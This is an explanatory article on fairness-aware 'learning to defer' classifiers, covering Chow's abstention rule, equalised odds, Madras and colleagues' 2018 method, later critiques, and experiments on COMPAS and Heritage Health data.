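# Learning to defer to human experts for fairness: penalising unequal errors or fixing the deferral rate

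## Classifiers that can abstain, and what equalised odds requires

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that studies classifiers that can pass some cases to a human expert. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, usually two, such as whether or not a defendant will reoffend, or whether or not a skin lesion is a melanoma. When classifiers are used for serious decisions, they often share a stream of cases with a human decision-maker. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) describes how courts and parole boards across the United States use software that estimates the chance of reoffending, which judges consult on bail and sometimes on sentences. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, though *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues,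 2025) notes that it gives little detail on how that oversight should work.

Someone therefore has to choose which cases the software decides and which go to the person. Sending the hard cases to the person can be a mistake. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, imagine a model that detects melanoma but is unreliable on the kind that lacks pigment. If the doctor is even less accurate on those lesions, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. If the doctor is biased against one group of patients, sending that group's cases to the doctor brings the bias into the final decisions.

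Madras and colleagues (2018) jointly trained a model and its rule for passing cases to human experts, with a penalty for unequal error rates between groups. Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, objected that this does not control the share of cases passed on, so the bill for experts could become very large. They instead fixed that share in advance.

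### Scores, thresholds and Chow's rule

Most classifiers first produce a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that a case is positive. "Positive" is the label for one of the two outcomes, such as reoffending or having melanoma. The classifier then labels the case positive if the score is above a threshold and negative if it is below. A threshold of 0.5 gives the fewest errors, which is the right aim if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. If wrongly calling someone positive does more harm than the opposite mistake, the threshold should be higher.

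A classifier that can abstain has a third option, which is to give no prediction. C. K. Chow worked out when it should do so in papers of 1957 and 1970. Suppose a wrong prediction costs 1, a correct one costs nothing, and an abstention costs a fixed amount c. For a case with score p, the expected costs are:

- predict positive: 1 − p
- predict negative: p
- abstain: c

Chow's rule is to take whichever of the three has the lowest expected loss. In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) write it as two thresholds on the score p. The classifier predicts positive when p is above 1 − c, predicts negative when p is below c, and abstains in between, where c is the loss for abstaining. If c is 0.2, it abstains on scores between 0.2 and 0.8. A defendant with a score of 0.9 gets a positive prediction, because the expected loss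 of 0.1 is lower than the 0.2 for abstaining. At a score of 0.7, the better prediction has an expected loss of 0.3, so the classifier abstains. Abstaining only helps when c is below 0.5, because with two categories the better guess is never wrong more than half the time.

The rule assumes that the score is a true probability, which is hard to estimate, particularly with deep neural networks. However, the rule doesn't need an exact probability. Charoenphakdee and colleagues observe that once the score is known to exceed 0.8, the decision is the same whether the score is 0.88 or 0.96.

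Chow's rule uses the same abstention penalty c for every case, which is a more serious limitation for a court or a hospital. With c = 0.2, the penalty is 0.2 whether the case goes to an excellent doctor or a careless one. Abstention becomes deferral when the expert's decision counts as the system's decision. The actual loss from passing on a case then depends on what the expert decides.

### Coverage and the deferral rate

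Coverage is the share of cases that the model decides itself. The deferral rate is the share it passes to the expert, so the two add up to one. When there is no expert, researchers usually call the share the model leaves undecided the reject rate.

The penalty per abstention, c, determines which scores lead to deferral, but the number of people deferred also depends on how the scores are distributed. When c is 0.2, the classifier defers defendants with scores between 0.2 and 0.8. If 150 of 1,000 defendants fall in that range, the deferral rate is 15% and coverage is 85%. If the same software moves to a county where 600 of 1,000 do, a judge who planned for 150 files has 600, even though c hasn't changed.

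The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes accuracy and coverage as competing goals. A classifier that decides only the ten cases it is surest of may be almost perfectly accurate but has no practical use. Accuracy on the decided cases therefore means little unless coverage is reported too. Researchers either compare classifiers at one fixed reject rate or plot accuracy against the whole range of rates. The survey also notes that some methods let users adjust the rate only indirectly, through a cost that influences it, and that when a method trains the classifier and the abstention rule together, changing the rate can require retraining both.

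Lenders and colleagues distinguish methods that attach a cost to each abstention from methods that fix a minimum coverage (the share of cases the model decides) and then minimise the error on those cases. A further variant fixes the tolerable error and maximises coverage. To set the cut-off for 90% coverage, the designer takes cases that the model has not trained on, ranks them by the model's confidence, and puts the cut-off at the 10th percentile. The model will then abstain on close to 10% of future cases, as long as they resemble the ones used to set the cut-off.

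### Two definitions of fairness on one table

A system can meet its coverage target and still make most of its mistakes on one group of people. Whether that makes it unfair depends on the definition, and two definitions matter most for this dispute. Demographic parity requires positive predictions to be equally frequent in every group, whatever the true outcomes. Equalised odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced, compares only people with the same true outcome. In symbols, with Ŷ for the prediction, Y for the true outcome and A for the group, it requires

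P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

For y = 0, equalised odds requires equal false positive rates, so among people who would not reoffend, the classifier wrongly labels the same share of each group "high risk". For y = 1, it requires equal true positive rates, and therefore equal false negative rates, so the classifier misses the same share of reoffenders in each group.

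The table below gives invented figures for two groups of 100 defendants. Half of group A and a fifth of group B go on to reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend, flagged as high risk | 40 | 16 |
| Reoffend, not flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Do not reoffend, flagged as high risk | 10 | 16 |
| Do not reoffend, not flagged | 40 | 64 |
| False negative rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 4 of 20 = 20% |
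| False positive rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 16 of 80 = 20% |
| Share flagged | 50% | 32% |

The classifier meets equalised odds exactly, since both error rates are 20% in both groups, but it fails demographic parity by 18 percentage points. To reach parity without changing its decisions in group A, it would have to flag 18 more people in group B. Only four unflagged people in group B would reoffend, so at least 14 of those 18 would not. Even if it flags all four, the false positive rate in group B rises to 30 of 80, or 37.5%, while the false negative rate drops to zero. These rates differ from group A's by 17.5 and 20 points. The average difference, 18.75 points, is the equalised-odds gap, the usual single measure of how far a classifier is from equalised odds. Madras and colleagues call this gap "disparate impact", but Schreuder and Chzhen and others use that term for violations of demographic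 parity.

The conflict is general. When the two groups have the same error rates, the difference between the shares flagged equals the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, multiplied by the difference between their reoffending rates. In the table that is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The product is zero only if both groups reoffend equally often, or if the classifier is useless because it flags reoffenders and everyone else at the same rate. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan prove this formally in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning.

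Hardt and colleagues criticised demographic parity for two reasons. A perfect predictor violates it whenever the outcome is more common in one group, but always satisfies equalised odds. Demographic parity also allows a lender to choose carefully among applicants from one group and carelessly among those from another if the acceptance rates match.

Critics of equalised odds point out that if groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, the most accurate classifier will generally have different error rates across groups, and forcing those rates to match makes it worse for some group than it could have been. *Classification* replies that the criterion draws attention to whom the mistakes harm. This argument became public over COMPAS, a risk score widely used in American courts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years were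 nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to receive a higher-risk label. Critics answered that differing rates of reoffending would produce such a gap. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai object that the data show whom the police arrest, and that no reliable data exist on who commits crimes. Their objection also applies to equalised odds, because error rates that are equal when measured against a skewed record of the outcome may be unequal when measured against the true outcome.

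### Penalty, constraint and post-processing

A designer who has settled on a definition can impose it during training or afterwards. (It is also possible to alter the data beforehand, which plays little part in this dispute.) During training there are two ways to do it. A penalty adds the unfairness to the quantity that training minimises:

error + weight × equalised-odds gap.

Suppose one candidate classifier has an error of 10% and a gap of 12 points, and another has an error of 12% and a gap of 2 points. With a weight of 0.1, the totals are 0.112 and 0.122, so training favours the more accurate classifier. With a weight of 0.5, they are 0.16 and 0.13, so it favours the fairer one. The preference switches at a weight of 0.2, but calculating that number requires knowing the errors and gaps of both candidates, so the designer has to choose a weight before knowing what gap it will produce.

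A constraint sets the limit directly, for example by minimising the error subject to a gap of at most 2 points. The designer knows the largest possible gap in advance, then finds out how much accuracy is lost by enforcing it. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) argues that penalties suit decision-making best, because a designer can vary the weight and see the whole range of trade-offs between accuracy and fairness.

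The expert's workload can also be limited with either a penalty for each deferral or a constraint, such as deferring at most 10% of cases.

Post-processing leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts the rule that turns its scores into decisions. Hardt and colleagues' version sets a separate threshold for each group. Raising a group's threshold lowers its false positive rate but raises its false negative rate, so a single threshold per group may not equalise both rates across groups. In that case, the method chooses at random between two thresholds in fixed proportions. If the model gives only yes-or-no answers, the problem is a linear programme with four unknowns, namely the probability of a final "yes" for each combination of group and original answer.

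Post-processing is practical because it works on a model that is already in use and whose training the designer may not control. However, it openly applies different thresholds to different groups. Training-time methods need access to the data and the training process, but they can balance accuracy and fairness better because they adjust the whole model for both. They lose that advantage if the original scores are the best possible, since Hardt and colleagues proved that post-processing such scores gives the most accurate classifier that meets equalised odds.

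Post-processing is compatible with constraints, and Schreuder and Chzhen use the two together.

### Whose decisions count

Once a model can defer, an error rate can cover only the cases the model decides or all cases, including those the expert decides. Madras and colleagues measure fairness on the whole system's output. Schreuder and Chzhen define demographic parity among the decided cases only, and warn that users of their method must ensure that the remaining cases are treated accurately and fairly.

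A model's own decisions can have equal false positive rates across groups while the whole system's decisions do not. Suppose each group has 100 people who would not reoffend. The model decides 80 of them in each group and wrongly flags 8, so its false positive rate is 10% for both. The expert decides the other 20 in each group and wrongly flags 2 in group A and 10 in group B. The whole system's false positive rate is therefore 10% for group A and 18% for group B.

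The system can also have equal false positive rates when neither the model nor the expert does. Suppose the model wrongly flags 4 of its 80 in group A and 12 of its 80 in group B, while the expert wrongly flags 8 of 20 in group A and nobody in group B. The system's false positive rate is then 12% in both groups. It passes this half of equalised odds only because the two opposite biases cancel, so it could fail with a different judge as the expert.

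## Learning to defer with an equalised-odds penalty

Madras and colleagues posted a first version of their method in November 2017 and presented the final version at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in December 2018. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits them with introducing the problem of learning to defer, in which training minimises a loss that depends on the expert's decisions.

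They describe a two-stage decision. The model looks at the features of a case, X, such as a defendant's age and criminal record, and either decides the case or defers it to an expert. The expert sees X and also side information, Z, that the model lacks, such as the defendant's answers in court. The designer can train the model but cannot control the expert.

Three functions make up the system:

- f(X), the model's probability that the case is positive
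- h(X, Z), the expert's probability that the case is positive
- g(X), the gate, which outputs s = 1 to defer the case and s = 0 to keep it

The system prediction combines them:

Ŷ = (1 − s) × f(X) + s × h(X, Z).

One of the two terms is always zero. If the model gives a defendant a 0.7 chance of reoffending and the judge gives 0.2, the system prediction is 0.7 when s = 0 and 0.2 when s = 1.

To train the model, the designer needs past cases that record the features, the true outcome and the expert's decision, but doesn't need to know Z or how the expert reasons. A NeurIPS reviewer of Madras and colleagues' paper struggled to think of situations with enough such data, and added that every expert has particular biases, so a model trained to work with one expert may not suit another. The published paper replies that the decisions could come from many experts, perhaps through crowdsourcing, and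 that research has found common trends in how people decide. The reviewer found this practical and raised the paper's score.

### What a deferral costs

When the model keeps a case, the system pays for the model's error. When it defers, the system pays for the expert's. Madras and colleagues measure both with the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome. A prediction that gave the true outcome a probability of 1 has a loss of 0. At 0.7 the loss is 0.36, and at 0.3 it is 1.20. The system loss is the sum over all cases of

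(1 − s) × model's loss + s × expert's loss.

The paper uses the symbol ℓ in two ways. In the first equations, ℓ is the log-probability, which is negative, and a minus sign in front of the sum turns the total into a loss. In the later equations, ℓ is a loss and the minus sign is gone. The formulas in this section use positive losses throughout.

Suppose three skin lesions are all melanomas, and the model gives each a 0.7 probability of being one. The doctor is good at recognising the first two kinds and poor at the third.

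| | Lesion 1 | Lesion 2 | Lesion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability of melanoma | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Doctor's probability of melanoma | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Loss if the model decides | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Loss if the doctor decides | 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.20 |
| Lower loss | doctor | doctor | model |

A classifier that incurs a fixed loss of 0.3 for each abstention would defer all three, because 0.3 is less than 0.36. The doctor's decisions would then produce a total loss of 1.48, higher than the 1.07 from leaving all three to the model. Deferring only the first two reduces the total to 0.63.

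In use, nobody knows the true outcome or the doctor's answer in advance, so the gate has to estimate from X whether the model or the doctor is more likely to be right. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best possible rule when every error adds 1 to the loss. It defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best guess. This is Chow's rule with the constant c replaced by the expert's chance of error on that kind of case. At a score of 0.7, the model's best guess is wrong 30% of the time, so the rule defers to an expert who errs on 20% of similar cases and keeps the case if the expert errs on 40%.

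Minimising the log loss doesn't always give the same rule. An expert who is right 80% of the time but always claims to be 99% sure has an expected log loss of 0.93, mostly from the confident mistakes. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports exactly that has an expected log loss of 0.61. A gate trained on log loss would therefore leave the case to the model, even though the expert makes fewer errors. Mozannar and Sontag prove a related result for a version of the loss with more than two categories, which counts the expert's errors directly but still uses the log loss for the model. Minimising this version need not lead to the rule with the fewest errors, even with unlimited data.

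The log loss also requires the expert to give probabilities, while most judges and doctors give a decision. Someone has to convert a plain "yes" into a probability, and if they choose 1, the loss is infinite whenever the expert is wrong. Later work usually avoids this by counting only whether the expert was right. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), for example, allows the loss for a deferral to be a weight times the expert's error (1 or 0) plus a fixed penalty for consulting the expert.

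### Abstention at a fixed cost as a special case

Rejection learning is the older approach, which uses Chow's fixed cost c. Madras and colleagues prove that it is the special case of learning to defer in which the expert has the same loss on every case. The two objectives, each summed over all cases, are:

- rejection learning: (1 − s) × model's loss + s × c
- learning to defer: (1 − s) × model's loss + s × expert's loss

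The two sums differ only in the factor multiplying the last s. If the expert's loss is always a, and a equals c, the sums are identical for every model and gate, so training has the same best solution in both.

If a differs from c, the designer can add a charge γ to each deferral, which then costs a + γ. Setting γ = c − a makes the two objectives identical again. For an expert who never errs, a is 0 and the charge is simply c. If the expert's loss is 0.5 and c is 0.2, then γ is −0.3, which is a discount on deferring. (In the paper's own notation γ sits inside the minus sign, so a charge there is a negative γ.)

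The NeurIPS reviewer objected to this last step. The paper first defines the deferral loss without γ, and the proof then adds γ with no mention that this changes the objective. For the original loss, the result holds only if the expert's constant loss equals the rejection cost. The published version leaves the theorem and proof unchanged.

The objection is correct, but the flaw is easy to fix. The theorem is only a claim that suitable values of the two charges exist, so one can choose c = a and leave γ at zero. The reviewer agreed that each rejection cost still corresponds to an expert with a particular constant loss. Mozannar and Sontag state the result in this simpler form by setting the expert's cost to a constant.

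Few human experts have exactly the same loss on every case, but the same result holds on average if their expected loss is constant. If a judge errs on 20% of cases whatever their features, the expected loss from deferring is 0.2 on every case, and the gate has nothing to adapt to. Learning to defer can only improve on a well-chosen fixed penalty for deferring if the expert's error rate varies with the gate's inputs.

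### Adding the penalty

The system loss does not measure how errors are distributed between groups, so Madras and colleagues add a penalty, D. This is the equalised-odds gap (the average difference between groups in the two error rates), calculated from the system prediction.

Training adjusts the model in many small steps. A small step usually leaves every yes-or-no decision unchanged, so error rates based on decisions can't be used to choose which way to adjust the model. Madras and colleagues calculate the error rates from probabilities instead. If the system predicts 0.3 for someone who would not reoffend, that person counts as 0.3 of a false positive.

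With the charge for deferring included, and the loss averaged over cases, training minimises

average system loss + γ × deferral rate + α_fair × D.

Here α_fair is the weight of the penalty.

The table below works this out for eight invented defendants, two for each combination of group and outcome. In each pair, the model decides one case and the expert decides the other. The figures are the probabilities given to the wrong outcome.

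| | Model's case | Expert's case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, would not reoffend | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| Group B, would not reoffend | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Group A, would reoffend | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Group B, would reoffend | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.30 |

The false positive rates differ by 0.20 and the false negative rates by 0.10, so D is 0.15. The model's false positives are 0.3 in each group, and the difference comes entirely from the expert. The average log loss over the eight defendants is 0.337. With α_fair = 1 and no penalty for deferring, the total loss is 0.487.

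Suppose the gate returns the expert's case in the first row to the model, which gives the wrong outcome a probability of 0.3 instead of the expert's 0.1. Group A's false positive rate rises to 0.30, D falls to 0.10, and the average loss rises to 0.368. The total is now 0.468, which is lower than the original gate's, so training favours the new gate. At penalty weights below about 0.63, the original gate would have the lower total.

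This change narrows the gap by giving a defendant in group A a worse prediction, and it helps no one in group B. Training could also narrow the gap by improving the predictions for group B, and it will do so where that gives a lower total loss, but the penalty is the same either way.

The gap is worth measuring on the whole system. Mozannar and Sontag tested a system that flags hateful or offensive tweets and passes some of them to a simulated expert. The false positive rates for tweets in African-American English and for other tweets differed by 23 percentage points with the classifier alone and by 3 points with the expert alone. When the system gave each tweet to whichever of the two seemed more confident, the difference grew to 45 points. With a different simulated expert, who made more errors on the other tweets, it was 15 points. A penalty on the classifier's own predictions would not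 have reflected either change.

The charge γ has a simpler effect. If each deferral in the melanoma example adds 0.2 to the loss, the loss for sending lesion 2 to the doctor is 0.42, and the model keeps it. A higher charge discourages deferral, but Schreuder and Chzhen object that it doesn't fix how many cases the expert receives. Exactly what γ did in the original system is also unclear, because Mozannar and Sontag found that the paper's description of it didn't match the released code.

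Madras and colleagues acknowledge that the proof about rejection learning does not carry over to the objective with the penalty. The proof replaces the expert's loss with a constant for each case separately. The penalty compares averages over whole groups, so the effect of deferring one person depends on what happens to everyone else. In the table, sending a group A defendant to a more accurate expert widens the gap only because group B's false positive rate is higher. Madras and colleagues tested the equivalence by experiment, with an expert who makes no errors, and report that it holds there.

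*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) cites fairness as an earlier motivation for learning to defer, but its own method has no equalised-odds penalty or other fairness constraint.

### Choosing thresholds after training

The gate's output is either 0 or 1, which makes the objective hard to minimise directly. Madras and colleagues offer two solutions. The simpler one starts with an ordinary classifier, in their case a neural network, and sets two thresholds on its score. As in Chow's rule, the system defers every case with a score between the two.

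Unlike Chow's thresholds, these come from a search and need not lie at equal distances from 0.5. Madras and colleagues use a separate pair for each group, so two groups need four thresholds. They draw 1,000 random combinations and keep the one with the lowest loss. Because that loss includes the expert's errors, the search adapts to the expert to some extent. Narrow deferral bands will score better if the expert is poor overall, but if the expert is poor only on group B, that group's band can shrink while group A's stays wide.

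With separate thresholds, the system needs each person's group to make a decision. Suppose the thresholds are 0.3 and 0.6 for group A, and 0.45 and 0.8 for group B. A defendant with a score of 0.65 gets a positive prediction in group A but goes to the judge in group B. Madras and colleagues assume that group membership is known. A court that doesn't record race, or isn't allowed to use it, could not apply separate thresholds by race.

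The other limitation is that the gate uses only the score and the group. Take two defendants from the same group who both score 0.7, one aged 22 and the other 45. The model has a 30% chance of being wrong about each. Suppose the judge errs on 40% of young defendants and 10% of older ones. The thresholds must treat the two alike, so the average chance of error is 30% if the model keeps both and 25% if it defers both. Deferring only the older one would lower it to 20%, but no choice of thresholds can do that. Madras and colleagues therefore didn't use this method in their experiment with an expert who is less accurate on some kinds of people.

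### Training the model and the gate together

Their second method makes the gate a separate neural network. It receives the features X as well as the model's score, so if the judge is unreliable on young defendants, it can learn to defer fewer of their cases. It outputs a probability of deferral, π. During training, the program draws s at random for each case, with probability π of being 1. In use, the system makes no random draw and defers whenever π is above 0.5.

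The expected loss on a case is

(1 − π) × model's loss + π × expert's loss.

For lesion 3 in the earlier table, this is 0.78 when π is 0.5 and 0.70 when π is 0.4. Training therefore lowers π for lesions like lesion 3 and raises it for lesions like lesion 1.

The random draw creates a technical problem. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it. A slight change in π usually leaves the drawn s exactly where it was, so there is no gradient to follow. Madras and colleagues solve this with the Concrete relaxation, which replaces the draw with a number between 0 and 1 that changes smoothly with π:

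s = σ( [log(π / (1 − π)) + log(u / (1 − u))] / T ).

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, T is a setting called the temperature, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If π is 0.6 and u is 0.5, then s is 0.6 at a temperature of 1 and 0.98 at a temperature of 0.1. As the temperature approaches zero, s approaches either 0 or 1. *The Concrete Distribution* (2016) notes that the resulting gradients are biased for the original yes-or-no problem but have low variance, meaning they change little from one draw to the next.

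The system loss can also be calculated without the draw, because the formula for the expected loss depends only on π. Mozannar and Sontag report that the released code uses π directly, although the paper describes sampling. Sampling and using π directly can give different penalties. If the difference between the groups is +0.1 on one draw and −0.1 on the next, the average size of the gap is 0.1, but the gap calculated from the averages is zero.

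Madras and colleagues add that it can help to stop the gradient from the gate to the model. The gate still uses the model's score, but training the gate no longer changes the model. The model then remains a good predictor on its own, which is useful if the expert is unavailable.

Mozannar and Sontag argue that stopping the gradient gives up much of the benefit of training the classifier and the deferral model together. They describe two groups of people and an expert who is perfect on the larger one. If the classifier can only separate positive from negative cases with a straight line, it should fit that line to the smaller group and defer the larger group to the expert. A classifier trained on everybody tries to fit both groups and may fit neither well. With a stopped gradient, the method comes close to a baseline that *Who Should Predict?* (2023) describes, in which the designer trains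 a classifier alone, trains a second model to predict the expert's errors, and defers when the classifier is more likely to be wrong than the expert.

Mozannar and Sontag tested this with linear models on 200 simulated data sets, each with two groups. Systems trained with their own loss, which treats deferral as one more category for the model to choose, were on average 2 percentage points more accurate than systems trained with their implementation of the 2018 method. The 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 4.1 points, so the advantage could be very small. A larger model with plenty of data should also lose less accuracy, since it can fit both groups.

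The 2018 method failed more completely in a second test, which involved sorting small photographs into ten categories with a simulated expert who was perfect on some categories and guessed on the rest. When the expert knew five of the ten, the method almost never deferred and reached 90.4% accuracy, about the same as the classifier alone. Mozannar and Sontag's method reached 93.4%. The 2018 method rarely deferred because its network eventually memorised the training photographs, so its loss on them fell to almost zero, while the expert's loss was still 0 for a right answer and 2.3 for a wrong one. The model therefore looked at least as good as the expert on nearly every training photograph, and the gate learned not to defer.

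The test was quite different from the method's original use. Mozannar and Sontag had to extend the method from two categories to ten, and because their expert gave answers without probabilities, they chose the probabilities behind the figure of 2.3 themselves. But any network that memorises its training cases will underestimate its errors on new ones, and a gate trained on the same cases will then defer too rarely. They suggest training the model and the gate on separate data.

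## What the 2018 experiments on court and health data showed

Madras and colleagues tested their method on two public data sets. They simulated the experts because records of real experts' decisions were difficult to obtain. The first data set is ProPublica's COMPAS data, used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The second is Heritage Health, from a competition on the data-science site Kaggle. It is used to predict a patient's Charlson Index, which measures how many other serious illnesses the patient has and which the experiment reduces to two categories.

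| | COMPAS | Heritage Health |
|---|---|---|
| Training cases | 7,718 | 46,769 |
| Test cases | 3,309 | 20,044 |
| Groups compared for fairness | race | age |
| Expert's extra information | violent reoffending | main medical condition |
| Model's error rate | 29% | 21% |
| Expert's error rate | 24% | 16% |

Each simulated expert is a small neural network, like the model, but it also receives one piece of information that the model lacks. The extra information lowers its error rate by 5 percentage points on both data sets, which means about 165 fewer errors among the 3,309 defendants in the COMPAS test set.

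On COMPAS, the simulated judge's extra information is whether the defendant went on to reoffend violently. Anyone who did has reoffended, so the judge has the right answer for those defendants, from a fact about the future that no real judge could know. The health version is more realistic, since a doctor would know a patient's main condition. A NeurIPS reviewer of Madras and colleagues' paper asked why they had chosen these features and how closely each was related to the outcome. The choice matters little for testing whether a gate can use a better-informed expert, but it makes the COMPAS results a poor guide to how much a real judge would add.

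### An accurate expert who ignores fairness

The first expert, the one in the table, was trained for accuracy alone. Madras and colleagues compared their system with rejection learning, which had the same fairness penalty but a fixed penalty for each abstention. When either system abstained, the same expert decided the case.

Madras and colleagues varied the weight of the fairness penalty and the penalty for deferring, ran each setting five times, and plotted the median accuracy of each system against its equalised-odds gap. On COMPAS, learning to defer had a better trade-off than rejection learning. Rejection learning in turn did better than classifiers that decided every case themselves, because it passed some cases to the more accurate expert. When the researchers separated the results by deferral rate, they found that most of the advantage of learning to defer came from the model narrowing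 the gap between groups, since the expert was already accurate.

The size of the advantage is hard to judge because these trade-offs were published only as curves. The accuracy axis of the COMPAS chart runs from 66% to 78%, so every difference in accuracy on it is smaller than 12 points. This experiment used the simpler version of the method, which sets thresholds on the score of a trained classifier. Madras and colleagues chose the thresholds on half of the test set and measured performance on the other half, about 1,650 defendants. An accuracy of 75% measured on that many people has a standard error of about 1 point. Error rates within one racial group and one outcome are less certain because they rest on fewer people.

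### A strongly biased expert

Madras and colleagues made a biased expert by training it with a fairness weight of −0.1, which turns the penalty for unequal errors into a reward. For example, if one candidate expert has a loss of 0.50 and a gap of 0.05, and another has a loss of 0.51 and a gap of 0.25, their totals are 0.495 and 0.485. Training chooses the second, more biased expert because its total is lower. The model that learned to work with this expert still had an ordinary positive penalty.

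Learning to defer again had a better trade-off than rejection learning. Madras and colleagues found that the system did better because it deferred at different rates for the two groups, which counteracted the expert's bias, and because it could change how much it deferred overall.

An invented example shows how each of these works. Suppose that, among people who would not reoffend, the model wrongly flags 25% in each group, while the judge wrongly flags 10% in group A and 40% in group B.

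| Share deferred, group A | Share deferred, group B | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 19% | 31% | 12 points |
| 40% | 10% | 19% | 26.5% | 7.5 points |
| 10% | 10% | 23.5% | 26.5% | 3 points |

Deferring fewer people from group B protects them from the judge's bias, but they then rarely get a human decision. Deferring fewer people from both groups narrows the difference further, but group A then loses most of the benefit of a judge who treats it well.

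The paper reports the group deferral rates and the trade-offs only as curves. The simulated expert's bias is easy to learn because the expert behaves the same way in training and testing, and the training data include its decision on every case.

### An inconsistent expert

The third expert has the extra information but is unreliable on one subgroup. Madras and colleagues reversed its predictions with 30% probability for defendants below the average age on COMPAS, and for men on Heritage Health. If the COMPAS expert originally erred on 24% of younger defendants, as it did overall, the reversals would raise that to about 40%. The expert became less accurate than the model overall, but was still more accurate on older defendants.

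The best policy is therefore to defer mostly older defendants, and the system learned to do so. It deferred more people from the reliable subgroup and fewer from the unreliable one than rejection learning did. This experiment used the version whose gate is a separate neural network, which can take a defendant's age into account.

Learning to defer was more accurate than rejection learning at every deferral rate. On COMPAS, its accuracy rose until roughly 40% of cases were deferred, then fell. The best systems were more accurate than either the model or the expert alone, so even an expert who is less accurate than the model overall can be worth consulting on some cases.

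But the gain was small. Suppose 40% of defendants are older than average and the system defers all of their cases and no others. Its error rate is then 0.4 × 24% + 0.6 × 29% = 27%, only 2 points lower than the model's. A gate that also picks out individual cases could do better, but the accuracy axis of the published chart stops at 74%, about 3 points above the model alone. The main comparison is good evidence that the gate adapts to an expert's weaknesses, but it doesn't test whether the fairness penalty works, because the penalty was set to zero.

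Madras and colleagues compared accuracy across four subgroups, defined by race and age on COMPAS and by age and sex on Heritage Health, and recorded the lowest subgroup accuracy for each system. Among systems with the same minimum subgroup accuracy, those that learned to defer had higher overall accuracy. The most accurate of these also had the highest minimum, so their gains did not come from lower accuracy for the worst-served subgroup. Madras and colleagues called this a "natural fairness property" and left it for future work.

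A reviewer objected that higher overall accuracy at the same minimum subgroup accuracy could mean more inequality. Suppose two systems are both 65% accurate on the worse-served of two equal-sized subgroups, but the first is 75% accurate on the other subgroup and the second is 79% accurate. The second system has higher overall accuracy, 72% rather than 70%, but a larger gap between subgroups, 14 points rather than 10. It is no less accurate for either subgroup, so whether it is less fair depends on whether fairness means equal treatment or the best result for the worst-off. Minimum accuracy also can't establish equalised odds, because it combines false positives with false negatives. Two subgroups could have the same accuracy even if nearly all the errors in one are wrong predictions of reoffending and nearly all those in the other are missed reoffenders.

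These results are also shown as curves. Each point is a single run, and only the run with the best overall accuracy is shown for each minimum. Picking the best of many runs can make both methods look better than they would in a typical run.

### What the reviewers thought was missing

All three reviewers liked the idea, but they disagreed about the evidence. One thought simulated experts were enough to show the method's merits, although real people would have improved the experiments. Another described the tests as two "rather simplistic synthetic scenarios". That reviewer also questioned treating age as a sensitive attribute when predicting illness, since age is a strong and arguably fair indicator of health. However, equalised odds allows older patients to receive more positive predictions if they are ill more often.

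A third reviewer wanted comparisons with other equalised-odds methods, such as the post-processing of Hardt and colleagues and a 2017 method by Zafar and colleagues. After reading the reply, the reviewer accepted that direct comparisons might be difficult. Those methods adjust a classifier's own decisions, but in a deferring system part of the gap in error rates comes from an expert whose decisions nobody can adjust. The paper includes a classifier with the same fairness penalty and no deferral, but it leaves open whether a stronger fair classifier could match the deferring system.

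The same reviewer suggested another useful comparison, with a fair classifier trained with the expert's extra information. If that classifier outperformed every deferring system, the designer should obtain the information for the model rather than build a deferral gate. Obtaining it isn't always possible, because the information may be private or exist only in a conversation with the defendant.

The comparison with rejection learning was also uneven, because learning to defer had the expert's decision on every training case, while rejection learning can train without any of them. The reviewer who raised this found the advantage of learning to defer unsurprising and suggested weighing the gain against the cost of the additional data. A simulated expert's decisions take no human time, but a doctor who spent five minutes on each of the 46,769 training patients would need almost 3,900 hours,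 or about two years of full-time work.

### Training on one expert and deferring to another

A system that needs thousands of decisions from each new judge would be impractical. The authors replied that designers could pool decisions from many experts, because experts show common trends. One of the two studies they cite is Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), on how factors outside a case affect judges' rulings. But a common trend helps only if the gate can detect it. If judges become harsher before lunch, a gate that receives only the defendant's features can't identify the affected cases.

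*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) compared pooled training with a system that adapts to each expert. The task was to sort small photographs into ten categories, and the classifier alone was 76.3% accurate. Each of the ten simulated experts was perfect on a different set of categories and always wrong on the rest.

| Categories each expert knew | Pooled training | Adapting to each expert |
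|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | −11.8 points | −3.6 points |
| 5 of 10 | −3.8 points | +4.9 points |
| 8 of 10 | +9.3 points | +12.7 points |

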